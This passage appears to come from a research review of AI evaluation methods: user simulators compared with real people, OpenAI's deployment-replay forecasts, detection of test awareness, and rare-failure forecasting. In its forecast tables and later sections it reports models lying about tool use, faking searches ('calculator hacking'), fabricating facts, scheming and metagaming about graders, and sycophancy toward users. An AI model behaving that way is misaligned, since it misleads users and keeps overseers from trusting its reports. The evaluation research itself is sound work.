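*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) responds partly to the Oxford findings. It argues that tests should include the stage before a patient has put the problem into words, when a doctor would be asking questions. It cites a classic study in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. The paper also reports adding a short instruction about this stage to models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but the tests used fixed scripts and a simulated patient. The Oxford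 results give little reason to trust a simulated patient to leave out the same details a real one would.

### 451 people in place of the simulator

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench allows a cleaner comparison. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer across all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent every time. Three separate groups of people each covered the full set, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

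The study combines six comparisons into one index:

Index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + outcomes + ratings) / 6

The first four cover how the customer writes, how much information each message contains, how the customer expresses doubt or seeks clarification, and how the customer reacts when things go wrong. Each is an average over several features of the messages. If a feature has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

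100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people were polite in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0 per cent of people's, which gives a score of 7.

To score outcomes, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty. They averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people across the levels, weighting each level by its number of tasks. This average is the expected calibration error, and the outcome score is 100 minus the error in percentage points. The ratings score is calculated similarly from the difference between the ratings that simulators and people gave the agent in a survey afterwards.

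| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 31.5 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Reaction | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 72.4 |
| Outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 90.4 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 71.2 |

The figures for people come from comparing the three human groups with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, scored 16.7 points lower than people. Style accounts for about 7 of those points and outcomes for less than 1.

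Of the three models in the table, GPT-4o wrote the least like a person, but its outcome score came closest to that of real people and nearly matched it. GPT-5.1 has a higher index than GPT-4o but a worse outcome score. A developer who picked a simulator by its index could therefore get less accurate success rates.

Most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent's job too easy. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators, so its failure rate was about two fifths lower with the most lenient simulator. A real customer tends to start by vaguely asking for help with a return, whereas a simulator may give a full name, email address, order number and date. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain ("This is ridiculous"), while simulators often politely suggested another approach. As a simulated user, GPT-4o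 changed its approach in 19.1 per cent of its messages, while people did so in 8.4 per cent of theirs.

More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Telling a simulator how people behave didn't reliably help either. The researchers wrote a prompt based on their findings and tested it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some features of the model's messages became more humanlike, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

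The study also casts doubt on the success rates. People judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the program's check to be successful, and 33 per cent of those that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong. A customer may be happy with an exchange that the company's policy forbids, and the program may mark an agent down for correctly refusing a forbidden request. But a simulator may match real people's results on the program's check and still be a poor guide to whether customers got what they wanted.

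### Dialects and countries

A simulator can also match some groups of people better than others. *Lost in Simulation* recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each participant did four of 18 shop tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. To choose the tasks, the researchers had run the benchmark five times with a simulated customer and taken three tasks for each number of times the agent succeeded, from zero to five.

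The simulated success rate across the 18 tasks was therefore 50 per cent by design. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2 per cent of the time. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks it never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks it completed with one three times in five.

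Chance probably explains part of the first gap. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent has a 33 per cent chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "hardest" tasks were probably easier than they looked. Chance explains the second gap less well. The agent completed about 68 per cent of all the shop tasks with the same simulator, so on tasks chosen for a 60 per cent score, it would tend to do better on a second try.

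The table shows the results by group. The first two rows include all ages and compare White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Participants from the other three countries were all aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
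| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The gap between the two American groups remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1 per cent against 33.4 per cent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences in success rates between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

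A company that tested its agent only with the simulator would have estimated the agent's average success roughly correctly for speakers of Standard American English, but overestimated it by more than 10 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. It would not have seen the difference between the two groups.

Simulated and human conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9 per cent of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5 per cent of those with people. With people, the customer was more often at fault, usually through a misunderstanding or by following only part of the instructions. A developer working from the simulated failures would focus on the agent's execution and might never teach it to notice that a customer is confused.

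The agent's score also changed with the simulator. Across all 115 shop tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Sonnet 4.5 did. Telling simulators to be less polite reduced the error for some of the groups they had matched worst, whereas the prompt for GPT-5-mini had failed.

### Deciding whether to trust an answer

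Customer-service tasks don't measure whether users believe what a model says, which is important when the answer is wrong. *Rel-A.I.*, an earlier study, measured this with 50 people. They saw the beginning of an AI's answer to a question and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the answers opened with strong, moderate or weak expressions of certainty.

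In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave the same 90 questions to language models playing the user. They compared the models' choices with the 15 published human rates, one for each subject and level of certainty. The table shows how often each relied on answers about law.

| Opening of the answer | People | Mistral Small | Phi 3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
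| Strong ("I'm certain it's") | 83.3% | 33.4% | 85.8% |
| Moderate ("I think it's") | 49.6% | 23.7% | 87.8% |
| Weak ("I'm not sure it's") | 7.3% | 7.3% | 69.3% |

Each simulated user closely matched people at one level of certainty and differed greatly from them at another. Testing with Mistral Small would make a confident wrong answer look much less dangerous than it is. Phi 3.5 mini hardly responded when the AI expressed doubt, so a developer using it might conclude that training a model to express uncertainty does little good.

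The two columns come from different methods. Phi chose freely, while the researchers recorded the probability Mistral Small gave each option. Of the four models tested the second way, Mistral Small had the lowest average error, 22.5 percentage points. Guessing the overall human average every time would have given an error of 27.2 points. Mistral Small put the 15 rates in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.84, mostly because it relied less on answers that were less certain.

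Giving the simulated users different personalities reduced Phi's average error from 37.8 to 20.0 points but raised its error on the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. Assuming that people trust an AI equally on every subject would have given an error of 4.6 on those differences.

Wang and Hu tested only open models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. All were much weaker than today's best models. They also had to guess which expression of certainty was paired with which question in the original study. Their results are good evidence against using these models in place of people, but weak evidence about newer ones.

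### Training a model to play the user

Training chat models to be helpful can also make them too accommodating when they play customers, so several groups have trained models to write like users. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trained models called UserLMs on the user's side of conversations and found that a better assistant isn't necessarily a better starting point. After this training, a model that began as a 1-billion-parameter assistant predicted users' real messages better than one that began as an 8-billion-parameter assistant.

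*HumanLM* (2026) describes a model that works out a user's beliefs and emotions, then writes a reply that fits them. In a study with 111 participants, its replies were more similar to real ones and more human-like than those from the other methods compared. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) instead rewards a model when a judge mistakes its messages for a real user's. A judge model rated the resulting messages as more human-like than those from other kinds of training. The researchers also asked 360 people to pick the real message from a pair.

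These results are about wording. Sounding like a person in casual chat is a different skill from following a page of instructions about a return, and the models did poorly as τ-bench customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, a UserLM scored 62.0 on the index and a version of HumanLM scored 46.9, while the best ordinary chat model scored 76.0. The UserLM sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

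Low scores are also hard to interpret, because a simulator can lower an agent's score either by being realistic or by having trouble following instructions. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a study in which agents did significantly worse after researchers trained the simulator to be more realistic, as one would expect if ordinary simulators are too easy. But the agent in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* also did worse with specially trained simulators than with people, which the researchers attributed to the simulators' trouble following instructions.

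More recent training has produced better simulators. *MIMESIS* (2026), from Meta and two American universities, describes a simulator with 9 billion parameters trained on human conversations and 13 patterns of real user behaviour. It scored 13.4 points higher than Claude Opus 5, the next-best model, on one benchmark of realistic behaviour. Agents trained with it also did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, even when tested with nine unfamiliar simulators. Because those nine were also simulators, they may share faults that testing with real people would expose.

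Detailed profiles of individual users may also help. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* cites earlier work, *SimulatorArena*, in which simulators with such profiles agreed more closely with people's ratings of AI assistants.

The best evidence on outcomes comes from *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). The researchers trained one copy of an assistant with a chat model instructed to play a user, and another with a model that had learned from real users. People then compared each copy with the untrained original. They preferred the first copy 50.6 per cent of the time, about what chance would produce, although it had earned higher scores from its own simulator during training. They preferred the second 58.1 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

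Testing each assistant with simulators it had not trained with revealed the same difference. A developer who can't afford a study with people can therefore get some evidence of whether an improvement is real by testing with a different simulator. However, the experiment measured the assistants' helpfulness, and a simulator that is better for training helpfulness isn't necessarily better at exposing dangerous replies.

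### From customer service to safety tests

Designers of safety tests have mostly checked whether their simulated users seem realistic. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, for example, chose the simulator for ImpactBench by having five of their own experts rate the realism of six candidates. Annotators also judged the realism of HAICOSYSTEM's simulated users and found them believable. Neither check compares how often the target model fails with simulated users and with real people, and GPT-4o's results on τ-bench show that resemblance can be a poor guide to outcomes.

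*The Average Patient* (2026) comes closer to safety testing. It compares the questionnaire answers of simulated psychiatric patients, played by 17 models, with those of real respondents who had the same total score. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real respondents. On most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level.

On a questionnaire that rates nine symptoms from 0 to 3, a person can score 12 with four severe symptoms and no others, or with three moderate symptoms and six mild ones. Simulated patients tend towards the second pattern. A test built on them would rarely include someone who sleeps and eats normally but thinks constantly about suicide, and that person may be much harder for a chatbot to recognize. Different prompts, published personas, larger models and more reasoning all reduced the problem, but none removed it. More simulated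 patients of the same kind would make the estimated failure rate more precise but would not add the missing cases.

Simulated users that cooperate too much could bias a safety test in either direction. If the simulated nurse mentions the wine before the model asks, the model will look safer than it is. But designers often instruct simulated users to press for a bad answer, and then the test may exaggerate the danger. OpenAI may have seen this with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose replies on self-harm got worse in simulated conversations but not on live traffic. Refund tasks don't involve that kind of pressure, so a safety tester can't infer the direction of the error from the inflated success rates on τ-bench.

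The human studies also provide little evidence about rankings. Both τ-bench studies had people interact with only one agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* also tested a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the order of the simulators stayed largely the same, but this doesn't show whether simulators and people would rank the agents the same way. The Oxford trial tested three models. Command R+ was the worst at naming a relevant condition alone and the best at mentioning one to participants, but the margins of error are wide enough that the reversal could be due to chance.

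*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Safety testers could already do some of this by having a volunteer play the sleepless nurse, much as the Oxford participants played the student with the headache. But Bean and colleagues acknowledge that people acting out a scenario don't feel the urgency and stress of a real emergency. In a test about suicide or psychosis, those feelings may determine what the person writes next.

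## Replays of real conversations and observation of deployed models

A developer can replay the conversations of people who turned to a chatbot in a real crisis to see how a new model would have answered them. OpenAI uses replays to forecast the behaviour of unreleased models, a method it calls Deployment Simulation. It is a form of prefix replay that starts from a random sample of ordinary conversations, whereas Anthropic's replay tests used conversations that users had shared through a feedback button. OpenAI also tests the forecasts' predictive validity directly by comparing them with what the model does after release.

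### From a recorded opening to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues divide the method into five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. First, they randomly select user messages from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after each selected message. Second, the model awaiting release, called the candidate, writes the next reply. If the sleepless nurse's conversation were in the sample, the candidate might receive her first four messages and the current model's first three replies, then write the fourth reply itself.

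Third, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the researchers' list. Fourth, the researchers add any important ones, write grading instructions for each kind and freeze those instructions. The share of new replies that the graders flag is the forecast. Finally, after the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the flagged share with the forecast.

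Freezing the graders stops the researchers from adjusting them after seeing the live results. It also makes a harsh or lenient grader affect both rates in much the same way. A close match therefore shows that replays predict the grader's verdicts on live traffic, but those verdicts could still be wrong.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern what the model says about subjects such as hate, self-harm and emotional reliance, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation.

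The sample leaves out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Someone who wants to talk about suicide might well choose a temporary chat, so the sample could under-represent some of the conversations that matter most.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's standard safety benchmark, a fixed set of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one.

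The first comparison tested how well the replays and the hard prompts predicted whether the real rate of a misbehaviour would rise or fall from one model to the next. For the nine kinds of misbehaviour that both methods cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts in 7. Across all 20 kinds, the replays were right about 84 per cent of such changes.

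The margin of 12 to 7 is less decisive than it looks. The two methods differed in only five cases, and three of those concerned extremism. The hard prompts produced no extremist replies from either the old or the new model, so they yielded no prediction, which the researchers counted as a miss. The replay rates for extremism were between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000 replies, which can amount to only a few replies. In the other ten cases, the replays were right nine times and the hard prompts seven times.

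Still, the hard prompts' failure here matters for static benchmarks generally, because a model can improve on prompts that designers chose for causing trouble while getting worse on the far larger number of ordinary messages. Random sampling can fail too. Both the hard prompts and the randomly sampled conversations predicted less disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.2 than from GPT-5.1, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

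The second comparison was between the forecast rates and the real ones. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast would be about 7 or 15. The table shows some forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
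|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was a clear success. The real rate more than tripled, so a developer who assumed no change would have badly underestimated it. The worst failure was the forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of only about three.

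Overall, the replays did not beat that assumption. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast with

score = −[k × log(p) + (1 − k) × log(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and k is the real one. Lower scores are better, and the score is lowest when p equals k. The replays scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but had a slightly worse average. Frequent behaviours affect this average most. Without fabricated facts, the replays would have come out ahead, and without lying about tools they would have been much further behind.

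Many of the rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of no change is hard to improve on. The replay forecast was closer to the real rate than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much, so it can't trust the replays only in those cases.

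The team registered its hypotheses publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, the team improved the simulation and filed new GPT-5.4 forecasts on 20 April. These were still blind, because no one on the team looked at the real results until the next day. Nine of the 13 large changes come from earlier models, whose results were already available when the team ran the replays.

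Williams and colleagues later found and corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method, including a wrong GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts (74 instead of 267.7). Before the corrections, the replays scored better than the hard prompts on eight of nine kinds of misbehaviour (p = 0.006). Afterwards, they scored better on six (p = 0.047). Because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, it does not treat the corrected result as confirmation.

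The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has been tested on only one known case, calculator hacking, which was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT across these releases. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and when the team later audited a simulated GPT-5.1 release, they detected it. An audit of GPT-5.4's live traffic found no new kind of misalignment. With about 700,000 conversations, the team could rule out any new misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies, but only by assuming that the audit notices everything that occurs at least ten times.

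### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the borrowed openings differ from the ones the new model will meet, or because the simulation doesn't run the model as the real product does. Williams and colleagues separated these by also replaying GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live conversations. The forecast error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast ÷ real rate = (replay on GPT-5.2's openings ÷ replay on GPT-5.4's openings) × (replay on GPT-5.4's openings ÷ real rate)

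The first ratio isolates the effect of the borrowed openings, because its numerator and denominator use the same model and simulation. The second isolates the effect of the simulation, because its openings all come from the same release. If the borrowed openings doubled a rate and the simulation halved it, the two errors would cancel out and the forecast would be right by luck.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this.

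That factor of 2.5 is a rare measurement of how much using another model's conversation histories distorts a replay test. The distortion was moderate, probably in part because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are close relatives and the sample was ordinary traffic. Anthropic's replays of conversations that had already gone badly are a harder case. The release of a model with new abilities is also harder, because people may ask it for things they never asked its predecessor.

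Openings also go out of date while a model is still in use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI changed system prompts and other settings during that time, so the variation doesn't come only from users. Williams and colleagues conclude that a sample from the last few weeks might have worked better than the long windows they used.

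### What a single new reply leaves out

Deployment Simulation fixes everything on the user's side, like a static benchmark whose items come from real people, and scores one reply per item. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

This result matters for the comparison between fixed and responsive tests because many studies with responsive testers found more failures in longer conversations. The findings are compatible. The openings in Deployment Simulation stop at random points, so many already contain a long exchange, and the method can include the twentieth reply of a conversation without simulating the previous nineteen. It also aims to estimate the share of all replies that are bad, in traffic where very few people are trying to make the model fail, while a tester that pursues a harmful goal is trying to make it fail. Williams and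 colleagues give no figures for the multi-turn experiments, so it's unclear how large an improvement they could have missed.

Replays can measure the share of replies that are bad, but that figure also leaves out information a safety team would want. If the old model never asked the nurse how she was, a candidate that asks can get credit for the question, but the replay can't show how it would have responded when she mentioned her mother's death. If the candidate is slightly too encouraging in every reply, each reply may pass. The method also can't show whether bad replies are spread across many conversations or concentrated in a few, or what anyone did after reading them. In the Oxford trial, people often failed to act on good advice, which would have counted as a success in a replay.

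This limit seems most likely to matter for emotional reliance, because a model that encourages dependence could change what its users write later, and openings recorded with an older model wouldn't contain those messages. GPT-5.4's real rate in this category was three times the forecast. The grader looked only at single replies in both cases, so the missing turns can't fully explain the gap, and the simulation's technical faults may have contributed.

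### Whether the model can recognize a replay

A model may behave better than usual when it recognizes a test, and a replay contains few clues that it is one. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether conversations containing GPT-5.2's replies came from real use or from an evaluation. The copy classed 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.12 per cent of replayed ones as evaluations. For six groups of traditional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 per cent.

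They also used monitors to search the model's written reasoning for two signs of awareness: explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, and what they call metagaming, which is any reasoning about how somebody oversees or grades the model. The table gives the share of conversations with each sign.

| Source of the conversation | Classed as an evaluation | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
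|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The coding and mathematics tests show why the first column needs careful interpretation. The model recognized these tests mostly by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. It could identify a mathematics exam almost every time and still solve the problems without considering who was grading them. In tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals, the monitors judged that awareness influenced the model's decisions much more often than in real or replayed conversations.

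None of the six groups contains simulated ordinary users or everyday safety conversations, so the figures near 100 per cent don't measure how easily a model would recognize a simulated nurse. OpenAI adds that many of its traditional evaluations also come from real traffic and don't have this problem.

Similar suspicion rates for real and replayed conversations are also weaker evidence than a direct comparison. The model judged each conversation separately, and it can find both groups suspicious equally often even if they differ in some other way it could detect. A stricter test would show the model a real and a replayed version side by side, as Kissane and colleagues did with Petri's coding audits.

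Some suspicion of being tested may be unavoidable. The false alarms in real traffic mostly involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. In a forum discussion under *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant said that, in both real and simulated use, the model also tends to mention tests when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly.

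### Replays for agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on things outside the conversation. If a candidate model edits a file or sends a request, the file or the service receiving the request may have changed since the original session. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the results of the candidate's actions. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some live services. A judge model then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5 per cent when it had all of them, close to the 50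 per cent expected from guessing.

This test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. The team improved the simulator over eight rounds against the same kind of judge, so a different judge might find clues that this one missed. As a further check, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own traffic and found rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones. They then forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. OpenAI still uses the method, and the GPT-6 Astra system card has a section on forecasts from internal coding traffic.

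### A public substitute for private conversations

Only a chatbot's developer has its users' conversations, so outsiders can't run Deployment Simulation as OpenAI does. They can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users agreed to let their conversations be published in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is useful to a regulator with no other source, but a customer choosing between two similar models would often choose wrongly.

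*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five models and examined where it fails. The error was at most a factor of about 11 for 95 per cent of the predictions. Six categories connected with agents and tools, such as claiming to have completed work, had errors about 37 times as large as the others. WildChat contains few conversations of that kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contain only a greeting.

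Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, and some kinds of dishonesty are hard to spot without it. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

WildChat's rankings were also close to those from Petri, a very different test in which an auditor invents scenarios and adapts over many turns. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat conversations on 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores. The rankings matched on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

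One possible explanation is that a model's conduct in short, ordinary chats reflects a general tendency that also governs how it behaves under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll also offer an explanation less favourable to Petri: common faults such as overcompliance and made-up facts drive much of its overall score, so the score measures rare and serious misbehaviour less well than its scenarios suggest. The list of models may also contribute, because both methods found a similar trend over time, and a mix of older and newer models is easier to rank than a list of only the latest.

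The OpenAI model that judged the replies might also have favoured those from other OpenAI models. The ranking hardly changed when o3, another OpenAI model, judged the replies instead, but both judges could share the same preference.

### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A product with hundreds of millions of users could produce many such failures every day.

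Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast failures that a small test hasn't produced. For each query in the test, they estimate the probability of a failure, either by sampling many replies or by reading the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

To do this they convert each probability into a score,

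ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how rare a score that high is. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a much larger set. The method relies on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate events such as once-in-a-century floods. For many kinds of data, the extreme upper end follows this pattern even if the rest doesn't.

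Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If p is the chance of failure, the base-10 logarithm of 1/p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase in the number of queries also reduces it by a third, the worst query in 10,000 has about a 0.2 per cent chance of producing a failure, and the worst in 100,000 has about a 1.7 per cent chance. A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failures.

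Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is still a wide range, since a forecast of 1 per cent could correspond to a true value anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence. Across all the set sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

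Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The models were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, which are now old.

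The method also assumes that queries in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. Jones and colleagues generated both with a language model and did not let the attacker react to the replies. An attacker who learns from each refusal will soon send messages unlike any in the test set, and the line fitted to the test queries may no longer apply. The experiments checked forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but real products need forecasts several orders of magnitude beyond that, which nobody has checked.

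Williams and colleagues suggest another way to find rarer failures: sample risky conversations more heavily, then correct the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. Suppose a filter marks 1 per cent of traffic as risky. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would include about 2,000 of these, but testers could deliberately draw 100,000. If 20 of those led to a failure and no unmarked conversations did, the estimated overall rate would be 0.01 × 20/100,000, or two in a million. The method works only if the filter marks the conversations that lead to failures. A failure that begins with an innocent-looking message would remain as hard to find as before.

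### What OpenAI learned from live use

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's checks. Results from the fixed tests generally looked good, as did those from a trial with a small number of real users, who seemed to like the new model. But some of the expert testers who had talked to it said it felt slightly off.

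OpenAI released the new model anyway. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model the next day.

The experts' unease supports using human testers who respond to the model, although the experts did not identify the fault. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it, because some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A fixed test of how often the model endorsed a bad idea might have caught the change.

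The trial with real users shows that evidence from real conversations can mislead. OpenAI measured whether participants liked the replies, and people often like flattery. In its first explanation, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Deployment Simulation might not have caught the problem either. Its 20 categories don't include ordinary flattery, so only its search for new kinds of misbehaviour could have found it.

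Four months later, OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a hotline when they first mention suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. OpenAI gave no rates, so outsiders can't tell how much riskier each later reply was. But it has access to the real conversations and had little commercial reason to invent the problem, so its disclosure is the best evidence from a live product in favor of testing long conversations.

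OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 per cent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that further changes had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. These improvements are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a rise from 20 to 30 per cent and a rise from 60 to 90 per cent are both improvements of 50 per cent.

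The same update lets ChatGPT keep short, temporary notes about warning signs in one conversation and use them in a later one, so that it can respond to danger signs spread across separate chats. A tester who replayed only the later conversation, without the notes, would be testing the model without information it had when it answered the user.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use of a model that works for hours or days revealed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and that the company paused access while it built new tests and monitoring.

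### Covert tests by the US government

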